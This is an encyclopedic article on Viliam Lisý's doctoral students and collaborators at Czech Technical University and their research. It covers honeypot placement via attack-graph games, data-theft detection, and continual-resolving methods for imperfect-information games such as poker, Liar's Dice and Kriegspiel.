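# Viliam Lisý's doctoral students and collaborators, and where their game theory went

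## Who worked with Viliam Lisý and the game theory they shared

Viliam Lisý is a computer scientist at the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU), where he leads the game theory group of the Artificial Intelligence Center. Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what others decide. Lisý works on algorithms that find good strategies in games too large to write out in full. Karel Durkota, Michal Šustr, Dominik Seitz and Vojtěch Kovařík all worked with him, on problems including decoys in computer networks, card games, and chess variants with hidden pieces. Kovařík has since moved into AI safety.

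Lisý's own doctoral thesis, *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Imperfect-Information Games* (2014), studied an algorithm that had transformed computer Go. A program using Monte Carlo tree search plays out many randomized simulations from the current position and records how each move fared. It steers later simulations towards the promising moves and finally plays the one that looks best. In Go, both players see the whole board. Other researchers had already adapted the method to games with hidden information, but mostly by analogy, and nobody had shown that any of their versions would reach optimal play even with unlimited computing time.

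Lisý proposed three versions that provably approach it. One is a small change to the standard method, for games in which both players move at once. The other two adapt counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), an algorithm that approaches optimal play by repeatedly shifting towards actions that would have done better. He tested old and new methods on nine games, including several kinds of poker and a tic-tac-toe in which the players cannot see each other's marks. In a simulated robot chase, the new methods beat the best earlier algorithm. His advisor was Michal Pěchouček, whom Czech Radio's *Matematika je pod brutálním útokem AI* (2026) introduces as CTU's rector.

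The group works on game playing and network security. Lisý's interests, as listed on his profile page, *Viliam Lisý*, include sequential games, learning in games, intrusion detection, honeypots (fake computers or services that mislead and detect attackers) and attack graphs (compact descriptions of the steps by which someone could break into a network). His grants have covered both areas. From 2013 to 2015 he led a project for the US Office of Naval Research Global on intrusion detection against a rational adversary, and from 2018 to 2020 he led one for the Czech Science Foundation on solving imperfect-information games during play. His publication list at Czech Technical University has papers in both areas for every year from 2014 to 2017. It includes the 2017 paper on DeepStack, the first program to beat professionals at no-limit Texas hold'em, and a 2018 piece titled "Game theory: from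 poker to network security". His newest game-playing grant is for work on large language model agents. According to the university's *Projects Supported by Grants 2026* (2026), he leads the project, "Advancing Large Language Model Agents through Game Playing", which runs from 2025 to 2027.

### Formal ties

Only one of the four researchers appears in the records as a doctoral student whose main supervisor was Lisý.

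Czech Technical University announced Michal Šustr's doctoral defence for 16 May 2025, with Lisý and Martin Schmid, another DeepStack author, as supervisors. The university's library holds the thesis, *Search in Imperfect-Information Games Beyond Poker*, but its record gives no defence date, and the university does not appear to have published the result.

Durkota's main supervisor was Pěchouček. The title page of his thesis, *Game Theoretic Approach to Security Configuration Problems* (2018), lists Lisý as supervisor-specialist, the second, expert supervisor whom CTU theses name alongside the main one. Lisý probably had a larger part in the work than this label suggests, since he and Durkota published together every year from 2014 to 2017, on attack graphs and data theft from networks.

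Kovařík worked with Lisý but was never his student. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry *Vojtěch Kovařík* lists a doctorate from Charles University, with a thesis in topology under Ondřej Kalenda. He and Lisý published a paper on the convergence of Monte Carlo tree search in 2013, well before Kovařík finished his doctorate. In his own 2014 thesis, Lisý thanked Kovařík as one of the direct collaborators who had taught him a lot. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, now lists their joint work alongside a paper of Kovařík's on extinction risk from AI.

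Less is on record about Seitz than about the others. According to the Artificial Intelligence Center's *Dominik Seitz*, he had interrupted his studies as of 2022 "to focus on professional development" and stayed on in part to teach undergraduates. The Center doesn't give his degree programme or supervisor, and no other public record appears to name a supervisor. His documented connection to Lisý is joint authorship. For example, the two wrote a 2021 paper with Kovařík, Šustr and David Milec on how to model poker.

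| Researcher | Doctoral thesis | Lisý's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karel Durkota | *Game Theoretic Approach to Security Configuration Problems* (CTU) | Supervisor-specialist, beside Pěchouček | Thesis dated May 2018 |
| Michal Šustr | *Search in Imperfect-Information Games Beyond Poker* (CTU) | Supervisor, with Martin Schmid | Defence announced for 16 May 2025 |
| Vojtěch Kovařík | *Absolute and non-absolute F-Borel spaces* (Charles University) | Co-author only | Doctorate in 2018 |
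| Dominik Seitz | None on record | Co-author; no supervisor on record | Studies interrupted as of 2022 |

The faculty's page about Lisý, Czech Technical University's *doc. Mgr. Viliam Lisý, MSc., Ph.D*, lists Milec and Ondřej Kubíček as his doctoral students. Milec's topic is play against opponents who are less than rational, and Kubíček's is reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) in large games with hidden information. The page also names Lisý as specialist for Petr Tomášek and Jaromír Janisch.

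Tomášek's main supervisor was Branislav Bošanský, and the Artificial Intelligence Center announced Tomášek's defence for 12 November 2025. He worked on games in which only one of the two players lacks full information. He tested his algorithms on pursuit games and on a model of an intruder gaining privileges on a computer system, so his thesis belongs to both of the group's lines of research. Czech Technical University's list of 2024 graduates records that Janisch defended on 8 October under Tomáš Pevný, while the university's *PH.D. DEFENSE OF Jaromír Janisch* names Lisý as advisor. Janisch studied deep reinforcement learning for problems in which a program must decide what information to acquire and in what order.

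The faculty is slow to update this list. In November 2025 it still included Janisch, thirteen months after his defence, and showed Šustr under an older working title. A name on the list is good evidence that Lisý supervised that person, who may no longer be a student.

### The ideas they shared

Lisý's thesis contains the definitions most of this work relies on. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. A game whose gains always add up to some other fixed number is equivalent, because shifting the scores makes them add up to zero without changing the game.

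In a game with imperfect information, players cannot see everything that has happened. The situations that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and she has to behave the same way in all of them because she does not know which one she is in. Simultaneous moves also fit this definition, because one can treat them as moves in turn, with the first hidden from the second player until he has made his own.

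On a page recruiting students, Lisý explains that a player with imperfect information must use the opponent's actions to work out what the opponent is hiding, while avoiding giving away too much through her own. He argues that people almost never have perfect information in network security, patrolling, auctions and negotiations, so he considers games with imperfect information substantially more important for practical purposes than chess or Go.

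Hidden information also makes randomness useful. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can beat anyone who always plays the same action. A player can avoid this with a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action, in this case one third. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against a given opponent's strategy. When each player's strategy is a best response to the other's, neither player can gain by changing only their own, and the pair of strategies is called a Nash equilibrium.

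In zero-sum games an equilibrium strategy comes with a guarantee that it lacks elsewhere. It secures a certain average payoff, the value of the game, against every opponent, including one who knows the strategy in advance. This gives a natural yardstick for any other strategy. Its exploitability is the value of the game minus what the strategy earns against a best response, or in symbols

expl(σ) = v − u(σ, br(σ)),

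where σ is the strategy, v the value, u the average payoff and br(σ) the opponent's best response.

Matching pennies is about the smallest game that shows all of this at work. Two players each show one side of a coin. If the sides match, the first player wins 1 from the second; if they differ, she loses 1. Her payoffs are these:

| | Opponent shows heads | Opponent shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **She shows heads** | +1 | −1 |
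| **She shows tails** | −1 | +1 |

In equilibrium, both players show heads half the time, and the value of the game is 0. If the player who wins when the coins match shows heads 60% of the time instead, an opponent who notices will show tails every round. She then loses 1 point in 60% of rounds and wins 1 point in the other 40%, an average of −0.6 + 0.4 = −0.2 per round. Equilibrium play would have earned her 0, so her exploitability is 0.2. If she shows heads with probability p, her exploitability is |2p − 1|, which rises steadily from 0 at an even split to 1 when she always shows the same side.

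Kubíček (2024), in the lecture slides *Solving Imperfect Information EFGs*, changes one number in the table so that two tails pay the first player 2 instead of 1. In the new equilibrium, both players show heads 60% of the time, and the game's value to the first player is 0.2. She shows tails less often even though two tails pay her more, because an opponent who fears the larger loss will lean towards heads, and she has to match him. An even split, which was optimal in the original game, now has an exploitability of 0.2, because an opponent who always shows heads holds her to an average of 0.

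Kubíček uses the same game to show why looking ahead, the basic technique of chess programs, fails here. Suppose a program chooses the first player's move by looking one step ahead and assuming that the opponent will reply with his equilibrium mix. Heads is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and tails is worth −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, so this calculation gives no reason to prefer the 60–40 mix to showing heads every time. Yet a player who always shows heads loses 1 a round to an opponent who notices. She needs the 60–40 mix because the opponent would change his reply if she departed from it, and a calculation that holds his reply fixed leaves this out. Šustr and Seitz later worked on continual resolving, which has to deal with this difficulty because it computes a new strategy for each situation while keeping it consistent with earlier play.

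For small games, a linear program, a standard kind of optimization, can find an exact equilibrium. The time it takes grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but some games are too large even for that. The version of no-limit Texas hold'em in the annual computer poker competition has more than 10^165 possible endings, by a count that Lisý cites, and a chase with two pursuers and one evader can have more than 10^180. At that scale researchers can only approximate an equilibrium, and exploitability measures how far the approximation is from one.

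Some of the older search methods did badly by this measure. Lisý found cases in which more computation time per move produced a more exploitable strategy. His CFR-based methods approached equilibrium very quickly, but classical tree search with his new rules for choosing which moves to simulate won the head-to-head tournaments on the large games. A more exploitable strategy can still win more matches if its opponents are unable to exploit it.

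The two results differ because exploitability is defined as the loss against an opponent who responds as well as possible. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of 0.2 a round to an opponent who exploits the pattern, but nothing on average to one who keeps tossing a fair coin. Equilibrium play prevents that loss but can also miss winnings. Against someone who always shows heads, a player who sticks to the even split averages 0 a round when she could earn 1. Lisý counts this as a drawback of continual resolving, which in aiming for equilibrium "fails to exploit even large systematic mistakes", and Milec's thesis topic is a response to it.

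The case for giving up some payoff to guard against an adapting opponent is stronger in network security. Durkota starts from the premise that defences which work in the short term lose their effect as attackers study them and learn to get round them. His games are not strictly zero-sum, since the defender's loss from a break-in need not equal the attacker's gain, and he treats a zero-sum version of his decoy problem as an approximation. The exact definition of exploitability given above does not carry over to such games, but the best response still applies, along with its underlying assumption that the opponent will adapt to whatever strategy the defender or card player chooses.

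## Karel Durkota's work on decoys in computer networks

Legitimate users have no reason to touch a honeypot, or decoy computer, so any contact with one is a sign of an intruder. But convincing decoys cost money to set up and maintain, and a well-informed attacker expects them and tries to avoid them. In *Optimal Network Security Hardening Using Attack Graph Games* (2015), Durkota and Lisý asked which decoys an administrator should add if the attacker anticipates them and picks the best plan he can. They wrote the paper with Branislav Bošanský and with Christopher Kiekintveld of the University of Texas at El Paso.

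### The defender moves first

Durkota and his co-authors modelled the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a choice and a follower responds to it. The defender leads by adding honeypots, or decoy machines, to the network. The attacker then learns how many honeypots of each type she has added, but not which machines are fake. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption and defend it as the worst case.

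The attacker earns a reward for each machine he takes over and pays for every step he tries, whether or not it succeeds. If he touches a honeypot, the defender detects him and the attack ends. Her own cost is the expected loss from captured machines plus the price of the decoys. She works out his best reply to each set of decoys she could afford and chooses the set that leaves her with the lowest cost:

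x* = argmin L(x, a(x)),

where x is a set of decoys, a(x) the attacker's best plan against it and L the defender's expected cost.

In a made-up example, one real server is worth 10 to the attacker, and the defender loses 10 if he takes it. An attack costs him 3, and each decoy identical to the server costs the defender 1. The attacker can either attack one machine at random or stay away.

| Decoys | Chance of hitting the real server | Attacker's expected gain from attacking | Defender's expected cost |
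|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 3.33 − 3 = 0.33 | 3.33 + 2 = 5.33 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 2.50 − 3 = −0.50 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

With three decoys, the attacker no longer gains by attacking, so the defender's only cost is the decoys themselves. A fourth would only add 1 to that cost. The third is worthwhile only because it deters the attacker. If he attacked anyway, her expected cost would be 5.5, slightly more than with two.

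### Finding the attacker's best plan

An intruder in a real network needs several steps, and the defender has to predict all of them. An attack graph records the actions an attacker can take and facts about the network, such as whether the attacker has access to a certain machine. Each action requires some facts to be true and, if it succeeds, makes others true. It also has a cost and a probability of success. Software can generate such graphs from network scans. A group of identical machines, such as twenty matching workstations, appears in the graph only once.

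An attacker's plan must specify what to do after every success and every failure, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of actions. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large case. The defender needs to know the attacker's best plan for each set of decoys she is considering.

Durkota and colleagues turned the attack graph into a Markov decision process, a standard model of one decision-maker acting under chance. It consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each such move. Here a state records what the attacker has achieved, which types of machine he has touched and which actions he could still usefully try. If an action has success probability p and touches a honeypot with probability h, it has three possible outcomes:

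- the attack ends at a honeypot, with probability h;
- the action succeeds, with probability p(1 − h);
- the action fails and the attack can go on, with probability (1 − p)(1 − h).

The algorithm works backwards from the ends of possible attacks and gives each state the value of its best action. It stores these values because different orders of the same actions often lead to the same state.

The algorithm prunes much of its search. When several actions would have the same effect, the attacker should start with the one that has the highest success probability per unit of cost, so the algorithm need not try the other orders. This rule can fail for actions that might touch a honeypot, so the algorithm does not apply it to them. It also calculates an upper limit on the value of each branch and drops the branch if a known alternative is worth more than that limit.

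The time saved depended on the network. On one with 41 possible actions, the algorithm finished in under a second, while SPUDD, a general-purpose planner, took 3,348 seconds. On a harder one with 36 actions, the algorithm took 406 seconds and SPUDD took 1,951. An earlier method that Lisý had helped develop ran out of memory on both.

Durkota and his co-authors then placed decoys in a typical small business network, with a database, a server, remote access and groups of workstations. They solved versions with six to eight types of machine, and the running time grew exponentially with the number of types and of decoys. In the seven-type version, six decoys were best if each cost 2% of the value of the machine it copied, and nine if each cost 1%. Placing decoys at random roughly doubled the defender's loss.

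With only one decoy, the defender did best to copy the server, although the database was worth twice as much. The server was a bottleneck on the way to the database, so a decoy there partly protected both. The defender copied the database only when she had three decoys.

### When the attacker is unsure of the network

An outside attacker rarely knows exactly what a company's network looked like before the defender added decoys. In *Approximate Solutions for Attack Graph Games with Imperfect Information*, Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2015) modeled an attacker who has only beliefs about which networks were likely. In their game, chance picks a network, and the defender sees it and adds decoys. The attacker then sees how many machines of each type there are, but can't tell two real servers from one real server and a decoy. The defender can exploit this confusion by choosing decoys at random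 with the right probabilities.

The extra uncertainty makes the game much harder to solve, so Durkota and his co-authors compared several approximations. In a case with 15 possible networks, they calculated that no strategy could bring the defender's expected loss below 643. The best approximation reached 645 in about three seconds. Another, which treated the game as zero-sum, reached 656 in half that time. Treating the attacker as fully informed gave a loss of 699, about 8% higher than the best approximation.

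In *Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games*, Durkota, Lisý and colleagues (2016) applied the model to a simplified version of a television company's network from a Swedish defence exercise. With three decoys, the defender did best by choosing at random which machines to copy. Three times in four she copied a tempting machine called adtv, among others, and otherwise she left it without a copy. An attacker who saw two adtv machines attacked, accepting an even chance of hitting the decoy. If he saw only one, he kept away. That machine was real in the network under study, but across all the networks he thought possible, a lone adtv was a decoy with probability 0.65. Durkota and colleagues describe him as finding it "too good to be true".

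The same paper compared the computed strategy with the choices of 45 people, including employees of security companies, attendees at a malware seminar and members of a research group at CTU. They played as both defenders and attackers in a much smaller game, in which decoys were free. The table gives the defender's average loss.

| Defence | Against the best attack on it | Against the average respondent's attack |
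|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic strategy | 207 | 189 |
| Respondents' own strategies | 285 | 167 |
| Uniformly random decoys | 317 | 162 |
| Best reply to the respondents' attacks | 302 | 111 |

The game-theoretic defence was the safest against an expert attacker but the worst against ordinary ones. Durkota and his co-authors concluded that people defended effectively against other people, but random placement did slightly better, so this result is weak evidence of the respondents' skill. They suggested that a defender might start with the human strategy and switch to the game-theoretic one as attackers adapt.

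The journal paper *Hardening networks against strategic attackers using attack graph games* (2019) covers much of the same material as the honeypot chapter of Durkota's thesis. It presents exact methods and faster approximations for much larger games. The approximations were often close to optimal and beat defences that ignored the attacker's response.

### How much depends on the estimates

An obvious objection is that no defender knows an attacker's costs, chances of success or beliefs. In the made-up example above, if an attack cost 2 instead of the assumed 3, the attacker would still attack despite the three decoys. The defender's expected cost would then be 5.5 instead of the 3 she planned for.

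Durkota and colleagues tested this by giving the defender a distorted attack graph while the attacker used the true one. In the first of these papers, they distorted success probabilities by up to 30 percentage points, and costs and rewards by up to 30%. With six decoys, the defender could have done only 17% better by knowing the true graph. Errors in the attacker's costs hardly mattered, even when they were as large as 95%, probably because a single step cost at most 200, while the machines were worth between 1,000 and 5,000. In the made-up example, the attack costs nearly a third of the prize, so a mistake about the cost can change the attacker's decision.

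Durkota and colleagues found that errors in success probabilities hurt the defender far more than errors in costs or rewards. When the attacker was also unsure of the network, errors of up to 20 percentage points in these probabilities left her about 25% worse off, compared with 5% for errors of up to 20% in costs or rewards.

In his thesis, Durkota also tested what happens when the defender is wrong about what the attacker knows. On three of the five test networks, exploiting the attacker's uncertainty gained the defender about 3%. If the attacker knew the network after all, her loss was about 9% higher than she had expected. A defender who doubts that the attacker is poorly informed therefore has good reason to use the simpler strategy, which is also much faster to compute.

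All these tests were simulations in which the attacker always chose the best plan for the graph he had. Durkota listed trials against real attackers as future work.

### Detecting data theft

The other half of the thesis is about detecting someone copying data out of a company. The defender sets how much each computer may upload before triggering an alarm, but she can tolerate only a limited number of false alarms. The attacker decides how much data to take in each period. Durkota used 12 weeks of Google Drive upload records from 5,864 users. Under the limits he computed, the attacker stole between a third and a half as much data as under simple rules.

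An attacker who could replace a user's normal uploads with stolen data took up to six times as much as one who had to send it on top of them. Durkota therefore suggested scheduling fake transfers and watching for any that went missing, which would expose an attacker who had stopped the normal traffic.

### Later research on the honeypot models

Other researchers took up the honeypot work. *Attack Graph Obfuscation* (2019) credits Durkota and his co-authors with the term "attack graph game", but objects that they tested a network of only 20 hosts and did not analyse larger ones. Durkota's team had measured how running time grew, but the growth was exponential, so the doubt about large networks is fair. Durkota wrote in his thesis that the algorithms were not yet scalable enough for large networks.

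The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) lists Durkota's work among honeypot models. *Integrated Resource Allocation and Strategy Synthesis in Safety Games on Graphs* (2024) cites the first attack-graph paper.

Network size has been a main concern of more recent work. Ngo, Guo and Nguyen (2023), in *Catch Me if You Can*, observed that researchers had tried earlier Stackelberg honeypot models only on networks of about a hundred nodes. Their method places decoys in graphs with hundreds of thousands of nodes, which represent accounts and permissions in Microsoft's Active Directory. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, chose decoy positions that give defenders more time to respond. *Learning Adaptive Defense Strategies* (2026) fine-tunes language models to place honeypots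 on attack graphs. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (2025) sets one defender against several attackers, which is close to an extension Durkota and his co-authors had proposed. These four works address the same problem as Durkota's, but that alone doesn't show that they built on his papers.

### From network security to machine faults

By 2020 Durkota was at NeuronSW, a Czech company also called Neuron Soundware. According to EIT, the European Union's innovation institute, the company monitors sound, temperature and pressure to predict mechanical failures. His colleagues there included Jan Tožička, with whom he had published papers on multi-agent planning in 2014 and 2015.

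*Neuron-Net* (2020), by Durkota, Linda and colleagues, describes their entry in a competition to detect faulty machines from recordings, with only normal sounds to learn from. They trained a neural network to tell whether two recordings came from the same machine. Their system then flagged a new recording if it was unlike its nearest neighbours among the normal ones. On average, the probability that it rated a random faulty recording as more abnormal than a random normal one was about 85%, compared with 73% for the organizers' baseline and 50% for guessing. This measure is called AUC (area under the curve).

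The next year's task was harder because operating conditions or background noise could change between training and testing. Tožička, Durkota and Linda (2021), in *Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection by Siamese Network and Auto-Encoder*, scored 67.8, which was 5.6 points above the baseline. Neither system uses game theory, because there is no opponent who changes a machine's sound to avoid detection.

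The 2021 report appears to be the latest public record of Durkota's work. None of the publications listed in his thesis is about AI safety, and he does not appear to have published a view on it since.

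## Michal Šustr and Dominik Seitz on hidden-information games beyond poker

Šustr and Seitz both worked on extending the methods of DeepStack, a 2017 poker program, to other games with hidden information. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) matched DeepStack against 33 professionals from 17 countries at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Over 44,852 games, it won an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per game. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizable margin. Eleven players finished the requested 3,000 games each, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin.

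Lisý, then at both the University of Alberta and CTU, was one of DeepStack's ten authors. He and Michael Bowling of Alberta had also devised a way to test a poker program for weaknesses by playing against it, choosing good replies on the assumption that nobody will bet again. This method won over three big blinds per game from each of four earlier programs, which would have lost only 0.75 by folding every hand. It lost to DeepStack. The test gives only a lower bound on how exploitable a strategy is, so a better test might still find a weakness in DeepStack.

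The earlier programs computed a complete strategy in advance. No-limit hold'em has more than 10^160 decision points, so the programs' designers had to merge similar situations until about 10^14 were left. DeepStack computes its strategy during play, and only for situations that arise.

### Solving the game one decision at a time

DeepStack's solver is a form of counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), in which a program repeatedly plays against itself. After each round it works out, for every action, how much more the player would have earned with that action than with her current mix. This difference is the action's regret. The program adds up the regrets over all rounds and sets the next strategy by the rule

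σ(a) = R⁺(a) / Σ R⁺(b),

where σ(a) is the probability of action a, R⁺(a) is its total regret, or 0 if the total is negative, and the sum runs over all available actions.

In the version of matching pennies where two tails pay the first player 2 instead of 1, both players start with an even split. Heads then earns her 0 on average, tails 0.5 and her mix 0.25, so tails has a regret of 0.25 and heads −0.25. In the second round she shows tails every time. Her opponent, following the same rule, shows heads every time, so she loses 1. Heads would have won her 1, so its regret rises by 2 to 1.75, while the regret for tails stays at 0.25. In the third round she shows heads with probability 1.75/2, or 87.5%. Her play swings widely, but its average over many rounds approaches the equilibrium of 60% heads.

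In a game with several moves, CFR applies this rule separately at each information set. It weights the regrets there by the probability that the player would reach that set if she were trying to, given chance and the opponent's strategy. The regrets are called "counterfactual" because the weight assumes she is trying to reach the set, even if her actual strategy rarely leads there.

DeepStack combines CFR with continual resolving. The public state is everything both players can see, which in poker means the face-up cards and the betting so far. DeepStack keeps two lists for the current public state. One is its range, the probability of its holding each possible hand given how it has played. The other gives a value for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on what he should be able to win with it. The procedure is as follows:

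1. On its turn, DeepStack uses the two lists to solve the game from the current public state onwards. It picks an action with the probabilities it has computed and discards the strategy.
2. It updates its range to reflect that action and takes the opponent's new values from the solution.
3. When a new public card appears, it rules out the hands that the card makes impossible and takes the opponent's values for that card from the last solution.
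4. When the opponent acts, it leaves both lists as they are.

DeepStack therefore never has to estimate the opponent's range, or to treat an unusual bet as the nearest one it has prepared for.

The opponent's values keep each new strategy consistent with earlier play. One way to enforce them is a gadget game, an artificial game built on top of the real one. After chance deals the hidden cards, the opponent looks at his hand and either stops and collects the value stored for that hand or plays on. Suppose earlier play held him to an average win of 3 chips with a strong hand and an average loss of 1 with a weak hand. If the new strategy folded to every bet, he could win a chip by bluffing with the weak hand, so he would play on with it. The solver does better with a strategy that calls often enough to hold him to an average loss of 1 with that hand again.

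Solving all the way to the end of a poker game would still take far too long. DeepStack looks a few actions ahead and asks a neural network to estimate the values beyond that point. The team trained one network on 10 million randomly generated situations after the fourth public card, and another on a million situations after the third. Moravčík and colleagues proved that, if the network's error is below ε and each solve runs CFR for T rounds, the strategy's exploitability is below

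k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. To act in under five seconds, however, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and the proof doesn't cover that shortcut.

### Monte Carlo Continual Resolving

All this is easier in poker than in most games. On his page about generalizing the method, Lisý points out that all actions in poker are public, the number of possible hidden states stays constant, and the game divides naturally into rounds. Kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players cannot see each other's pieces, has none of these properties. A player learns that her opponent tried an illegal move but not which one, and the number of possible positions grows exponentially.

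*Monte Carlo Continual Resolving for Online Strategy Computation in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Kovařík and Lisý, 2019) reformulates continual resolving for any two-player zero-sum game in which the players remember what they have seen and done. It puts two positions in the same public state if at least one player cannot tell them apart, or if a chain of such pairs connects them. A player may now move several times within one public state, or be unsure whether the opponent or chance is acting.

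Phantom tic-tac-toe, in which players see only their own marks, shows why the gadget game needed changing too. A player who tries an occupied square has to choose again, and her opponent learns nothing about the failed attempt. He may then be unable to tell a position from a later one. The original gadget game can fail in such cases, so Šustr and colleagues built theirs from only the earliest positions in each group of positions the opponent can't tell apart.

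They then replaced DeepStack's solver with a Monte Carlo version of CFR, which samples one possible course of the game at a time instead of working through all of them. This version needs no neural network, so the researchers could try continual resolving on new games without first training one. Lisý had earlier helped develop Online Outcome Sampling, which also works on any game of this kind but starts every sample at the beginning of the game, even when the match is nearly over. The new method saves time and memory by starting from the current point in the match.

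The main theorem limits the exploitability of the resulting strategy. With high probability,

expl(σ) ≤ C × (2/√T₀ + (2N − 1)/√T),

where T₀ is the number of samples before the match, T the number in each later solve, N the number of such solves and C a constant that depends on the game, the sampling and the probability required. With three solves and 10,000 samples at every stage, the bracket comes to 0.02 + 0.05 = 0.07. With 40,000 samples it is 0.035. Halving the limit thus takes four times as much computation.

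The proof assumes that the program has the exact values of the strategy it has computed. Calculating them would require searching the whole game tree, so in practice the program estimates them from its samples. One version also reused data from earlier solves, which worked better in most cases but had no proof.

Šustr and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of game. In their version of Goofspiel, players bid secretly for point cards and learn only who won each bid. In Liar's Dice, players bid on everyone's dice while seeing only their own.

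| Game | What stays hidden | Histories in small version | Histories in large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofspiel | The opponent's bids | 41,331 | about 4 × 10^19 |
| Liar's Dice | The opponent's dice | 147,456 | about 2 × 10^10 |
| Generic poker | The opponent's card | 23,760 | about 8 × 10^8 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | The opponent's marks | None tested | about 10^10 |

The program became less exploitable as it got more time per move. It was less exploitable than ordinary Monte Carlo CFR in Liar's Dice but more exploitable in Goofspiel, probably because its estimates of the opponent's values settled at different speeds. In the small versions of Liar's Dice and poker, these estimates settled long before the strategy became good. In Goofspiel and phantom tic-tac-toe, they were still changing slowly.

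In direct matches, the method lost to information-set tree search, an adaptation of the Go algorithm with no guarantee of approaching equilibrium, in every game except small Liar's Dice. It was especially poorly suited to phantom tic-tac-toe, where the public state records only how many moves the players have made, so moving to a new public state rules out very little. Against a random player, the two versions of continual resolving won 22% and 26% of the maximum payoff, while two versions of tree search won 51% and 53%.

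Šustr and colleagues replied that tree search is often severely exploitable and that their program merely failed to find the strategy that would exploit it. This is plausible, since Lisý's thesis had found the same mismatch between exploitability and match results. In large Liar's Dice, one version of the program even did slightly better against a random player (82% to 75%) than a tree search that beat it head to head. But tree search would still have been the better choice for winning matches. Šustr and colleagues suspected that continual resolving would do much better in small versions of turn-based computer games such as *Civilization*, and left that for later work.

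### What a position is worth

A chess program can stop looking ahead at some depth and assign a number to each position it has reached. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kovařík, Seitz and colleagues, 2019) examines what can replace that number when information is hidden. Seitz and Kovařík contributed equally to the paper, and Lisý was one of their co-authors.

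Even matching pennies shows the problem. Suppose the first player places her coin under her hand before her opponent shows his. How much heads is worth to her depends on how he replies, and his best reply depends on how often she chooses heads.

| How often she chooses heads | His best reply | Value to her of heads | Value to her of tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Tails | −1 | +1 |
| 40% | Heads | +1 | −1 |
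| 50% | Anything | Anywhere from −1 to +1 | The opposite of heads |

The same position is worth −1 or +1 depending on what she would have done in a position that never arose. At exactly 50%, even her full strategy doesn't determine the value, because all his replies are equally good. A neural network trained to predict these values therefore has no unique correct target, although Kovařík and colleagues encountered no problems from this in practice.

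Their replacement takes a public state and both players' ranges and gives a value for each information set in that state, as DeepStack's network already did for poker. Kovařík and colleagues proved that, in general, a program needs the whole public state, because changing the probability of one possible position can change the value of any other position in the same public state.

They also found that values can be correct for everything the players actually do and still mislead CFR. Their example begins with a round of matching pennies in which two heads pay slightly more than 1. The first player can then either do nothing or "go mad" and give her opponent 1,000 points. She would do nothing. But suppose a value function is computed as if she would go mad after any choice her current strategy never makes. This doesn't affect her expected payoff, since those situations never occur.

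CFR starts with an even split and then moves the first player to heads and her opponent to tails. She now loses 1 every round. Switching to tails would win her 1, but the value function is based on her then giving away 1,000, so it gives the switch a value of −999. She never switches, and her average strategy approaches always showing heads, which is highly exploitable.

The remedy is to also require correct values in situations a player could reach by changing only her own strategy. Kovařík and colleagues proved that depth-limited CFR approaches equilibrium with such values. They also showed that a program can obtain them by solving the rest of the game, then substituting a best response wherever a player's strategy was not optimized because play never got there.

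In experiments on three quite different games, even a simple neural network trained on randomly generated situations learned these values accurately enough for CFR to produce strategies with low exploitability. The theory also covers a rival approach by Noam Brown, Tuomas Sandholm and Brandon Amos that had previously seemed unrelated. In their approach, the opponent chooses among several ready-made strategies when the lookahead ends.

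Games like Kriegspiel remain difficult because a public state can contain a huge number of positions, and the network needs a probability for each one. Lisý acknowledged that a suitable representation might not exist and proposed value functions that work from a sample of positions, or particles. Šustr took up the idea in his thesis, *Search in Imperfect-Information Games Beyond Poker*, which proposes a particle-based neural network.

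### A general model of games

These methods require knowing which information is public, but the standard description of a game, a tree format dating from 1953, doesn't record this. It gives information sets only for the player about to move and leaves out what the other player knows. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) proved that the missing information can't, in general, be recovered from the tree. The paper's own model is the factored-observation stochastic game, in which every move changes the state of the world and gives each player a private observation and a public one. In poker, a card dealt face down is a private observation and a card dealt face up is a public one. Kovařík and Lisý wrote the paper with Schmid, Bowling and Neil Burch, who were then at DeepMind. *Meta-Learning in Self-Play Regret Minimization*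 (Sychrovský, Schmid and colleagues, 2025) based its description of games on this model. Schmid and Bowling co-wrote both papers, so the later one doesn't show that the model spread beyond its creators.

### Šustr's work with Schmid

In his later papers, Šustr worked increasingly with Martin Schmid, his other thesis supervisor. Czech Technical University's *Ing. Michal Šustr* lists a 2021 paper he wrote with Schmid, Moravčík and others but without Lisý. It addresses a problem that had already come up in the 2019 tests. A program that computes its strategy during play may choose differently each time it faces the same situation, so it has no fixed strategy whose exploitability can be measured. Šustr and his co-authors proposed a standard called soundness, which compares the program's worst-case results with those of a near-equilibrium strategy.

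In *Learning not to Regret* (2023), Sychrovský, Šustr and colleagues trained a neural network in advance to speed up the solving of many similar games. A poker program, for instance, repeatedly solves similar games that differ in their public cards. Each round of CFR during play can require slow calls to another neural network, so reducing the number of rounds saves a lot of time.

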